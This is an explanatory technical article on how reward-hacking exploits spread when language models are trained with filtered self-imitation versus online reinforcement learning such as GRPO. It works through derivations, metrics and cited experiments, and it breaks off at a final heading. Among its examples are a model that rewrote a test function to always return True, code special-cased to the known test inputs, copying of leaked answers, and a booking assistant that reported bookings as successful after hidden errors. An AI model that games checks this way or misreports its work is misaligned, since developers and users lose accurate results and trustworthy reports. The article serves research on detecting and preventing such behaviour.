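# How fast verifier exploits spread under filtered self-imitation and under online reinforcement learning

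## The two training loops and how exploits are counted

A language model can learn from its own attempts at a task if a verifier, meaning an automatic check, scores them. For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the model's program on a few inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with an answer key, or a second language model can judge the answer if no key exists. Verifiers are cheap and need no human graders.

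Verifiers also make mistakes. A test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes judge models that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Training reinforces whatever passes, so a model can get better at passing without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Verifier exploits can spread under two families of training methods. In filtered self-imitation, the model learns to imitate its own outputs that passed the verifier. In online reinforcement learning, the model changes slightly after each small batch of new, scored outputs. Which method spreads exploits faster depends partly on what we count and what we divide that count by.

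### One task, two loops

One exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, asks for a function that returns the largest number below n that divides n evenly, so 15 should give 5. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed their models two tests for this exercise, which checked that the inputs 3 and 7 each give 1. Because both inputs are prime, a function that always returns 1 passes both tests, and one of their trained models wrote such a function.

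Filtered self-imitation begins with sampling. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 64 programs for each introductory coding problem, with enough randomness that the programs differed. They then ran every program against the tests and discarded the failures. They kept at most 10 passing programs per problem so that easy problems, where nearly every program passes, wouldn't dominate the dataset. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on only the kept programs, training it to predict them token by token, just as it would learn from human-written solutions.

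The developer then either stops or has the fine-tuned model generate a new batch. One cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is a round. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model in every round and used the improved model only to generate samples, while other versions continue fine-tuning the latest model. Restarting from the base model limits drift, but it does not stop exploits from carrying over, because the model trained in round one generates the data for round two.

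The best-known name for this family of methods, expert iteration, comes from a 2017 method in which the model imitated expert moves found by a search procedure. With language models, the "expert" is often just the model plus a filter. When scores have no natural pass mark, the filter keeps the top scorers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did this with ratings from simulated users.

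Online reinforcement learning also samples and scores programs, but it uses the scores differently. The common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the current model writes a group of programs and the verifier scores them. If one of four programs passes, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their average is 0.25. The passing program is 0.75 above the average, and the others are 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages, about +1.7 for the passing program and −0.6 for each failing one. The update makes the tokens of the passing program more likely and those of the failing programs less likely, within limits on how much one update can change these probabilities. Many implementations also add a penalty for straying from a reference model. The loop then repeats with the slightly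 changed model.

If all four outputs pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't push the model either way. This is one reason groups tend to be large (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the related reason that an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), doesn't need a group because it trains a second network to estimate the expected score.

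Suppose the one passing program is the function that always returns 1. GRPO gives it the +1.7 and filtered self-imitation adds it to the dataset, just as they would for a genuine solution.

Singh and colleagues distinguish the two families by where the samples come from. Online methods sample from the newest model, while theirs samples from a model frozen at the end of the previous round. The families also differ in how they treat rejected outputs, which GRPO makes less likely and self-imitation ignores. A method can share one of these features with online training without sharing the other. *DeepSeekMath* describes an "online" rejection-sampling method that draws from the current model but imitates only correct answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a self-imitation loop called RAFT that refreshed its samples every 1,024 prompts, which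 is close to online sampling. A head-to-head test of the two families may therefore change the source of the samples, the treatment of rejected outputs, or both.

Developers also use the methods in sequence. Meta used only rejection sampling for early versions of its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models, and for later versions it applied PPO after rejection sampling.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an accepted output that does not do the intended task. It comes in three main kinds.

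Test tampering means changing, overwriting or bypassing the tests or the grading code. Khalifa and colleagues built an arithmetic puzzle to study it. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits both its solution file and the test file. One model, asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, submitted an empty expression and rewrote the checking function to always return True.

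Special-casing means writing code for the known inputs only, without changing the tests. For the divisor problem, that code could be "if n is 3 return 1, if n is 7 return 1, otherwise return 0".

In judge exploitation, an output gets a high score from a judge model, a reward model or a user for something other than its quality. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on simulated user ratings. When the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through.

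Two studies can report very different numbers for the same run if they differ on whether an accidental bug counts as a hack. Khalifa and colleagues describe a program that sorts a list and caps each step in a sensible general way, but does not set the first element to 1. The program passes the visible tests but is wrong. They do not count this as hacking because nothing in the code targets the tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, count every incorrect accepted response as a hack. This broad count suits a question about training, because the update reinforces the buggy program as readily as the cheating one. The narrow count is also informative, because an accidental bug on one problem may not give the model anything to reuse on the next. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error exploitable only if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to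 reinforce it.

### Hack rate, hacked share and onset

Suppose the model writes 100 programs, 40 pass, and 10 of those 40 are exploits. The hack rate is the fraction of all outputs that are exploits, 10/100 = 10%. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are exploits, 10/40 = 25%. Moya and colleagues write the acceptance probability as p and the hacked share as q, so the hack rate is p × q = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

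The two numbers need not move together, as two invented later batches show:

| Batch of 100 | Pass | Exploits | Correct | Hack rate | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 25% |
| Later, case 1 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12% | 20% |
| Later, case 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 50% |

In case 1, the hack rate rises but the hacked share falls, because honest solutions grew faster than exploits. In case 2, the pass rate rises while the number of correct programs falls. Moya and colleagues derive the general condition for this second pattern, in which reward rises while correctness falls. It occurs whenever the shift towards exploits among accepted outputs removes more correct outputs than the higher acceptance rate adds.

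Khalifa and colleagues argue for dividing by passing outputs only, at least on coding benchmarks. A model that fails every test has a hack rate of zero, whether or not it would cheat if it could. Their "total reward hacking rate" on those benchmarks is therefore a hacked share and isn't comparable with hack rates reported elsewhere. The hacked share can also mislead, because real verifiers reject some correct answers, which shrinks the denominator and raises the share even when the number of exploits stays the same.

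In self-imitation, a cap on samples per problem can change the hacked share. Suppose an easy problem yields 60 honest passes and a hard one yields 5 passes, all exploits. The hacked share among accepted outputs is 5 in 65, about 8%. After a cap of 10 per problem, the dataset holds 10 honest programs and 5 exploits, so a third of what the model imitates is exploits. A study should report whether it measured the hacked share before or after the cap.

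*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. Because this hack rate is a share of all sampled outputs, a model that passes only 40% of the time cannot reach onset, even if every pass is an exploit. For runs that never reach the threshold, the paper records the last training step as the onset.

### How studies find the exploits

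These numbers can't be computed from the training logs alone, because they depend on correctness labels that the logs don't contain. Moya and colleagues prove this for a setting in which the verifier accepts every correct answer. Relabeling any accepted outputs from correct to wrong leaves the prompts, samples, scores and gradients unchanged, so no algorithm that reads only the training record can distinguish the two cases.

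Exploit counts most often come from held-out tests. The verifier uses a few tests, the researchers keep the rest, and a program that the verifier accepts but that fails the remaining tests is a suspected exploit. Ordinary bugs can cause the same failure, so Khalifa and colleagues had a language model read the suspicious code and decide whether it was an exploit. The model's agreement with human labellers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Extra tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of MBPP, another set of Python exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong.

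Held-out tests also miss exploits that yield working code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair a software project from a bug report but instead found the published fix and copied it. A correct copied fix would plausibly pass every held-out test. Copying is an exploit if the task was to work out the repair, but not if the task was only to make the code work.

Another approach changes the task so that honest and dishonest outputs differ. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, alters tests so that an honest solution cannot pass, which makes any pass evidence of hacking. A similar method puts an answer in the prompt as a hint, replaces it with a wrong one, and checks whether the output follows the hint. Both methods measure how the model tends to behave on altered tasks and cannot label samples already in a training set. They can miss a model that cheats only when the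 shortcut gives the right answer. They can also count obedience as cheating. For example, *COBALT* (2026) studies models that abandon a correct program because faulty test feedback contradicts it, and classifies that as reward hacking too.

Tampering detectors compare the test files before and after, or search for known tricks. A file comparison is enough in the arithmetic puzzle, where every exploit requires editing a file. Elsewhere it misses special-casing and judge exploitation, since neither changes the tests. Validation tends to cover only the submissions a detector flags. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 400 submissions that an automatic criterion had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were. This suggests that the criterion raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many hacks the criterion missed.

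### What a matched comparison holds fixed

A matched comparison runs both methods from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same verifier, and reports each method's budget.

The same starting model means the same checkpoint with the same training history, because a little cheating in earlier fine-tuning data can change what later training does. The same tasks means the same tasks in the same order, since Deng and colleagues found that order can shift the onset of exploitation. The same verifier means the same settings and the same access to the test files. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of one mathematics checker disagreed on about half of a set of correct answers.

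Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more, and were off by about 24% on average. Comparing methods with one run each is therefore very weak evidence unless the gap between them is large.

Even then, "faster" needs a yardstick, and there are four candidates: samples drawn, gradient updates made, reward reached, and distance from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw outputs from the trained model, ask how many times likelier each one is than it was under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average:

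KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over outputs y drawn from π,

where π is the trained model and π₀ the starting one. It is zero if nothing has changed. A model that reproduced only its 40 accepted programs out of 100, in their old proportions, would make each of them 2.5 times likelier, for a KL of log 2.5, or about 0.92.

Suppose two runs both reach a hack rate of 20%. The self-imitation run draws 64 programs for each of 1,000 problems, keeps 9,600 of them, and fine-tunes on those in batches of 32. The online run draws 1,024 programs per update and needs 100 updates.

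| Yardstick at a 20% hack rate | Self-imitation | Online | Faster spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn | 64,000 | 102,400 | Self-imitation |
| Gradient updates | 300 | 100 | Online |
| Pass rate reached | 60% | 50% | Online |
| KL from the start | 1.5 | 6 | Self-imitation |

The verdict is split two against two, even though nothing about the two runs is in dispute. Onset has the same problem, because one online "step" is a single update and one round of self-imitation is 300 updates.

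The best measure depends on the developer's concern. The first row matters to a developer who pays for sampling, and the third to one who plans to train until the score reaches a target. At equal pass rates, the hack rate and the hacked share rank the methods in the same order.

KL is the least reliable of the four for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the highest-scoring one without any training. Reinforcement learning looked slower to over-optimize when plotted against KL, but much like best-of-n when plotted against the score being optimized. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms, because a model can drift far in directions unrelated to the score, while a small, well-targeted change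 can alter its behaviour a great deal. In *Back to Basics* (2024), which compares methods closer to the two loops, RAFT and an online method ended at the same KL with different rewards when the drift penalty was weak.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses a KL budget to measure optimization effort, and its scaling law fitted two different selection procedures. For exploits, KL also depends on how rare the exploit was at the start. Making an exploit certain requires a KL of at least log(1/f), where f is its starting frequency. That minimum is about 2.3 for an exploit the model already produced one time in ten, and about 9.2 for one it produced one time in ten thousand.

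## How one verifier score becomes two different updates

A pass/fail verifier gives an exploit and an honest solution the same score, so any difference in how fast the two methods spread exploits must come from how each method uses that score. On a single prompt, both methods first move the model in the same direction and differ only later. Short derivations explain most of the differences, but they don't replace running both methods.

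### The same first step

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, and let p be the acceptance rate, the sum of π(y) over all outputs the verifier would accept. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that quantity fastest.

The simplest online method, the plain policy gradient, climbs p itself. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), its gradient is

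∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), summed over accepted outputs y.

Filtered self-imitation raises the log-probability of the outputs it kept. On average, output y makes up a fraction π(y)/p of the kept set, so the first gradient is

Σ (π(y)/p) ∇log π(y) = ∇p / p = ∇log p, with the same sum.

So the first imitation gradient is the policy gradient divided by the acceptance rate. Davis and Recht (2025) prove this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves it and builds an online method on it. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the imitation gradient is 25 times longer at an acceptance rate of 4% and 1.6 times longer at 61%. For a single prompt, changing the learning rate cancels this difference.

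Davis and Recht show that in the idealized case of very large groups, GRPO's gradient is ∇p/√(p(1−p)), so GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, whereas imitation maximizes log p. Both functions increase with p, so for a single question all three methods have the same optimum.

Davis and Recht call the accepted outputs correct, but their algebra uses only the verifier's label. Gupta and Joshi likewise point out that an idealized proof that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

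### One round of perfect imitation

The identity holds only while the samples come from the current model. After the first gradient step, filtered self-imitation keeps fitting samples from the old model, so its target does not change. If the fit becomes perfect, the new model generates each accepted output y with probability π(y)/p and never generates a rejected one.

The probability p is the sum of p_G, the probability of a correct output, and p_H, the hack rate. Perfect imitation multiplies p_G and p_H by 1/p. This raises the hack rate on the prompt from p_H to p_H/p but leaves the hacked share at p_H/p. If the model solves a hard prompt honestly 2% of the time and exploits it 2% of the time, one round raises the hack rate from 2% to 50%, while the hacked share stays at 50%.

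A formula from evolutionary biology gives the same jump. The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is an output's trait score, T is the average score over the model's outputs, and ω is an output's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance term, called selection, is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability. The other term, called transmission, measures changes in the trait score of a fixed output. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output, such as whether the output is an exploit, because updating the model doesn't change that output's score.

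Let s be 1 for exploits and 0 otherwise, so that T is the hack rate. Perfect imitation sets ω to 1/p on accepted outputs and 0 on rejected ones, so its mean is 1, as required. The covariance is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = p_H/p − p_H, and adding this to the old hack rate, p_H, gives a new rate of p_H/p. For the hard prompt, the hack rate rises from 0.02 to 0.50, a change of 0.48.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on GRPO but ran no imitation arm. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems whose prompts included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in evaluation. When they were right 25% of the time or less, the effect stayed near zero. The example problem has four options,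 so following suggestions that are right 25% of the time would earn no more reward than guessing. Averaged over three runs per condition, the equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured value.

So a shortcut can spread even under a sound reward if it correlates with passing. Soubki and colleagues say the equation can account for a change but not forecast it, because ω is known only after the update. The exception is perfect imitation, where ω is known beforehand. A newer framework, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), also aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

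The share stays constant only on average. With 16 samples on the hard prompt, the chance of no accepted sample is 0.96¹⁶, or 52%. The chance of exactly one is 35%, and that sample is as likely to be an exploit as an honest solution. A model that fits it perfectly will then either always exploit the prompt or never exploit it. Over many unrelated prompts these random differences cancel out, but if the prompts share one exploit, a chance early draw can matter a good deal.

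### Why online updates can shift the share

Online reinforcement learning has no fixed target of this kind. Its objective is p, and Davis and Recht point out that any model that puts all its probability on accepted outputs maximizes it. This holds even if every output is accepted because of cheating. Which of these models training ends with therefore depends on the path it takes.

Moya and colleagues give an example small enough to solve. A model can give only three answers to one prompt: a correct one, an exploit and a rejected one. Each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer likelier. Under the plain policy gradient, the log-odds of the exploit against the correct answer change at the rate

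(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The update raises each accepted answer's logit in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so the more common accepted answer increases its share of accepted answers. Solving the equations for a model that starts at 10% correct, 30% exploit and 60% rejected shows that the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 75% to 96% by the time acceptance reaches 99%. If the model instead starts at 30% correct and 10% exploit, the hacked share falls from 25% to 4%.

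Imitation on the same three answers starts in the same direction, as the identity implies, so its hacked share also rises at first. But its target is the old 75%, so the share returns to 75% as the fit improves. Stopping the fine-tuning early would leave the share somewhat above 75%.

In this toy model, continued online training amplifies a common exploit and suppresses a rare one, while a full round of imitation preserves the exploit in either case. The two methods can therefore diverge, and the difference favors online training when the exploit is rare.

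*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives what GRPO would converge to with a penalty for straying from a reference model, without clipping, if each iteration fully optimized its objective. The solution multiplies the reference probability of every accepted output by one factor and that of every rejected output by another. On any one prompt, the hacked share of accepted outputs therefore stays at the reference model's value, as it does in perfect imitation. This is not guaranteed when a penalized run stops early or when there is no penalty.

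### When the hacked share grows

Real models share parameters between outputs, so a push towards one answer drags others along. Moya and colleagues derive a growth condition that allows for this. They divide outputs into correct (G), exploits (H) and rejected (N), and define for each group an average score s, which is the gradient of the log of the group's total probability. In other words, s_H is the parameter change that makes exploits likelier fastest. If the model follows the exact gradient of p, the log-odds of exploits against correct outputs grow at the rate

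p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ],

where q is the hacked share and the dot measures how well two directions line up. The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The second term in the bracket is the hack bias. Exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay fixed. It creates a feedback loop in which more exploits produce a stronger push towards exploits.

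The first term is the leakage from correctness to hacking. It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. Suppose short programs pass more often than long ones, and exploits are shorter still. A model that learns from its correct outputs to write shorter programs then becomes more likely to produce exploits. Leakage can be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the bias, the share falls.

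In the three-answer model, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q exceeds one half. Shared parameters can move this threshold. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple model with eight prompts, shared features, exact gradients and an initial acceptance rate of two thirds. When the hacked share started at 30%, below the three-answer model's threshold, it still grew, as did acceptance, while correctness rose at first and then fell. Correctness fell throughout the run that started at 50% and rose throughout the one that started at 10%. A small neural network showed the same three patterns.

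The same bracket also governs the first step of imitation, because the gradients are parallel. On one prompt, they differ only in the factor in front, which is p(1 − p) for the plain policy gradient, √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1 − p for imitation. At an acceptance rate of 4%, these factors are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.96. If the hacked share starts to grow under one method, it starts to grow under the others too, and at equal learning rates it grows fastest under imitation. But developers tune learning rates separately for each method, so equal rates aren't a natural basis for comparison.

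*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result about GRPO under faulty verifiers. In its model, wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if the reverse is true. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary. However, the result depends on the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, and an exploit, once found, may pass every time. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones meets the condition, but a solution that uses such an exploit still earns more reward on average than a correct one.

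#### A test on a language model

Moya and colleagues then tested whether the growth they predict still occurs with noisy samples and an ordinary optimizer. Their model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with two digits, following a rule table. The verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers.

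GRPO then ran for 20 rounds of two prompts with eight responses each, 320 responses in all, with no penalty for straying from the starting model. On test prompts, averaged over five runs:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correctness | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs changed in the same direction on all three measures. With a second starting mixture that had fewer rejected answers, the hacked share rose from 61.2% to 99.5%.

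The experiment had no filtered-imitation arm, so the result covers only one method. If the prompts were all alike, the derivation above predicts that one perfect round of filtered imitation would leave the hacked share at 56% and raise correctness from 30.5% to about 44%. The three-answer toy model, started from the same proportions and run to the same acceptance rate, ends at a hacked share of only 72%. The gap between 72% and 97.8% suggests that shared parameters caused much of the increase in the hacked share. Copying the hint is a single habit that earns reward on every prompt, while an honest solution has to apply a different rule table each time.

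The test's starting conditions were also unusual, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model the exploit and it already made up most of what the verifier accepted. Under those conditions, 320 samples were enough for GRPO to complete the exploit's takeover. We can't infer from this what GRPO would do with an exploit that makes up 2% of accepted samples.

### Rejected samples and clipping

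GRPO also uses the outputs that imitation throws away. Mroueh writes out its weights for a pass/fail reward:

- accepted output: +√((1 − p)/p)
- rejected output: −√(p/(1 − p))

On a prompt with 4% acceptance, GRPO gives a rejected output a weight of only −0.20. At 61% acceptance, the weight is −1.25, which is larger in magnitude than the +0.80 on an accepted output. GRPO therefore learns mainly from successes on hard prompts and weights each failure more heavily than each success on easy ones.

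Making rejected outputs less likely does not separate exploits from honest solutions, because the verifier accepted both. For a fresh batch, subtracting the group's average score does not change the direction of the average update on a prompt. The average of ∇log π(y) over all the model's outputs is zero, so pushing the model away from failures amounts to pushing it towards whatever passed. In practice, batches are small and steps are finite, so rejected samples can affect how varied the model's outputs remain, which matters for finding new exploits.

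Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. GRPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch, and from the second step onwards the samples come from a slightly older version of the model, as they do in imitation. For an accepted output, the objective stops rewarding increases in probability once the output is 1 + ε times as likely as when the model sampled it. For a rejected output, it stops rewarding decreases once the output is 1 − ε times as likely.

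If ε is 0.2, a batch stops directly reinforcing an accepted exploit once the exploit's probability has risen 1.2-fold. A perfect round of imitation on the hard prompt raises that probability 25-fold. Online reinforcement learning would need about 18 batches at the limit to match this, and the model would have to sample the exploit again in each batch. This is only a rough guide, because implementations usually apply the limit token by token and updates on other prompts can also raise the exploit's probability.

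### Prompts compete for the update

With many prompts, the factors that cancelled on a single prompt matter because they determine how much each prompt counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the methods by the weight they put on each prompt's ∇p. The plain policy gradient gives every prompt a weight of 1, GRPO gives 1/√(p(1 − p)), and a method that maximizes log p gives 1/p, which favours hard prompts the most.

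This is a problem if exploits are concentrated on hard prompts. A model that can solve a task honestly will often do so, and exploits will be a small share of its passes. On a task it can hardly solve, exploits may be half of the passes. Any rule that gives extra weight to rare passes then gives extra weight to exploits.

If one output in 16 passes, p is 1/16 and GRPO gives that output a weight of √15, or about 3.87. If 60% pass, each passing output gets a weight of about 0.82. The single pass on the hard prompt counts almost five times as much as a pass on the easy one, whether it is a correct solution or an exploit.

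In filtered self-imitation, the weight on each prompt depends on how the developer builds the dataset. If the developer pools every accepted sample, a prompt contributes in proportion to p, which cancels the 1/p in the identity. The first gradient over the whole pool then has the same direction as the plain policy gradient over all prompts. If the developer instead keeps the same number of accepted samples per prompt, hard prompts count for more, and the gradient moves towards that of log p.

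Online methods can adopt the same emphasis. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which divides each prompt's update by the number of accepted samples. As the group grows, the update approaches the gradient of log p. On a set of mathematics problems, MaxRL produced larger gradients on prompts with acceptance near zero, and in longer runs it found at least one passing answer on more training prompts than GRPO did. The paper counts that as a benefit, which it is when the verifier is sound, but the experiments did not measure exploits.

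### An example with easy and hard prompts

Suppose a training set has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, and the model writes 16 outputs for each. On an easy prompt, 60% of outputs are correct and 1% are exploits. On a hard prompt, 2% are correct and 2% are exploits. The expected counts are:

| | Outputs | Correct | Exploits | Accepted | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,280 | 768 | 12.8 | 780.8 | 1.6% |
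| Hard | 320 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 50% |
| All | 1,600 | 774.4 | 19.2 | 793.6 | 2.4% |

If the developer keeps every accepted sample, exploits make up 2.4% of the fine-tuning data. Keeping only one accepted sample per prompt, chosen at random, nearly triples that share to 6.8%. Practically all 80 easy prompts supply a sample, and 1 in 61 of these is an exploit, which gives 1.3 exploits on average. A hard prompt has at least one accepted sample 48% of the time, so the 20 hard prompts supply an average of 9.6 samples, of which 4.8 are exploits. In total, the dataset holds 6.1 exploits among 89.6 samples.

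Under GRPO, exploits receive 6.1% of the positive weight. At the true acceptance rates of 61% for easy prompts and 4% for hard ones, an accepted sample has a weight of 0.80 on an easy prompt and 4.90 on a hard one, so exploits receive 12.8 × 0.80 + 6.4 × 4.90 = 41.6 out of a total of 687. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, drops the division by the standard deviation. This changes the weights to 0.39 and 0.96 and lowers the exploits' share to 3.5%.

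*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the corresponding weight for MaxRL as (1 − p)/p, which is 24 on a hard prompt. The table lists the rules together. For imitation, the weight is the average chance that the developer keeps an accepted sample.

| Training rule | Weight, easy prompt | Weight, hard prompt | Exploits' share of positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate every accepted sample | 1 | 1 | 2.4% |
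| GRPO without the division | 0.39 | 0.96 | 3.5% |
| GRPO | 0.80 | 4.90 | 6.1% |
| Imitate one accepted sample per prompt | 0.10 | 0.75 | 6.8% |
| MaxRL | 0.64 | 24 | 20.1% |

Imitation and online training each have a version that gives exploits little weight and one that gives them much more, so the ranking does not separate the two families. *Don't Let Gains FADE* analyses an online method that gives exploits even more weight. The method is designed to get at least one success in a group, so it rewards an output only if it is the group's sole success. With 16 samples, an easy prompt here almost never has exactly one success, so nearly all the reward goes to hard prompts, and half of it goes to exploits.

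These figures depend on simplifications, two of which make imitation look better than it is. The online weights use the true acceptance rate, but a group of 16 can't show a rate of 4%. It has either no passes and contributes nothing, or at least one, which gives a measured rate of 6% or more. Averaging over possible groups lowers GRPO's figure from 6.1% to about 4.8% and MaxRL's from 20.1% to 12.3%. This agrees with a result Gupta and Joshi cite, that group-based scoring underestimates the advantage on hard prompts. GRPO without the division stays at 3.5%.

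Positive weight also leaves out the rejected samples. If we convert the push away from failures into an equal push towards accepted outputs, again at the true rates, exploits get 3.5% of the total under GRPO and 2.4% under GRPO without the division. The 2.4% matches pooled imitation exactly because the two methods have the same average direction. GRPO therefore gives more weight to exploits on hard prompts than pooled imitation does, but by a factor of about 1.5, not the 2.5 implied by the table.

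What happens after a whole round? Assume a perfect fit on each prompt separately, using the true probabilities and not a finite sample. Every prompt now has an acceptance rate of 100%. The hacked share is still 1.6% on each easy prompt and 50% on each hard one, but a hard prompt now yields as many accepted outputs as an easy one. In the next round, the overall hacked share is

(80 × 1/61 + 20 × 1/2) / 100 = 11.3%.

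The share was 2.4% before. It has not changed for any single prompt, and the whole rise comes from hard prompts supplying more of the accepted outputs. Over the same period, correct outputs rose from 48% to 89% of all outputs, so a developer watching either the pass rate or true accuracy would see a successful round.

The perfect fit is the most generous of the assumptions. About half of the hard prompts produce no accepted sample among their 16 outputs, so imitation has nothing to fit there. If the model's behavior on those prompts doesn't change, the next round's hacked share is 7.0% instead of 11.3%. If each prompt is fit separately, keeping one accepted sample gives the same expected result as keeping all of them, so the cap matters only because real models carry what they learn from one prompt to another. An exploit that transfers well, such as overwriting a test file, could also spread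 from the hard prompts to the easy ones, which this arithmetic ignores.

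## Experiments that ran both methods on the same tasks

If the derivations are right, one full round of imitation roughly preserves the hacked share on each prompt, while continued online training can greatly raise or lower it. Few experiments can check this, because researchers rarely train the same model both ways on a task that rewards cheating and then count the cheating. The closest match used leaked answers, and a looser match used simulated users. Two other studies ran both methods but measured only performance on the intended task.

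### Copying a leaked answer

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the correct answer in each training prompt. In the math problems, from the BigMath collection, the leaked answer looked like a problem ID. The coding tasks contained a similar leak. The reward depended only on the final result, so a model could copy the leaked answer and write a plausible derivation around it.

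They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and stopped once it had begun to use the leak, at step 10 on BigMath and step 20 on code. For one round of filtered self-imitation, they sampled answers to the whole training set from this partly hacked checkpoint, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on a random subset of them for five epochs. The other arm used reinforcement learning with no measures to stop the hacking.

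The study reports two accuracies for each model. True accuracy counts an answer only if the model gets it right both when the hint is correct and when the researchers swap in a wrong one. Loophole accuracy is accuracy on prompts that contain the correct hint. It also counts problems the model solves while ignoring the hint, so it isn't a hack rate, and Wang and colleagues report it only as a diagnostic. Subtracting true accuracy from loophole accuracy leaves the answers that were right only with the correct hint, which is roughly the hack rate. Dividing that by loophole accuracy gives roughly the hacked share. The last two columns below are estimates made this way and do not appear in the paper.

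| Task and model | True accuracy | Loophole accuracy | Estimated hack rate | Estimated hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 42.0% | 11.5% | 27% |
| BigMath, after imitation | 32.0% | 45.8% | 13.8% | 30% |
| BigMath, after reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 92% |
| Code, starting checkpoint | 19.6% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 60% |
| Code, after imitation | 15.9% | 54.6% | 38.7% | 71% |
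| Code, after reinforcement learning | 16.2% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 80% |

The estimates are probably a little high, because a model is counted as hacking even if it can solve the problem but gets distracted by a wrong hint or makes a mistake on the second attempt. Still, they are within about a point of the "reward hacking ratio" that Wang and colleagues tracked in the same paper. That ratio reached 92% on BigMath and 81% on code during reinforcement learning.

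On BigMath, imitation left the hacked share about where it was, while reinforcement learning more than tripled it and nearly eliminated honest solving. The code results are less clear because there were only 271 test problems. Under imitation, true accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.9%, or from 53 solved problems to 43, and chance could produce a gap of that size. Reinforcement learning ended at 44. The two methods therefore reduced honest solving by about the same amount, but differed in how many additional problems the model learned to pass by cheating.

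#### Why this doesn't give a speed

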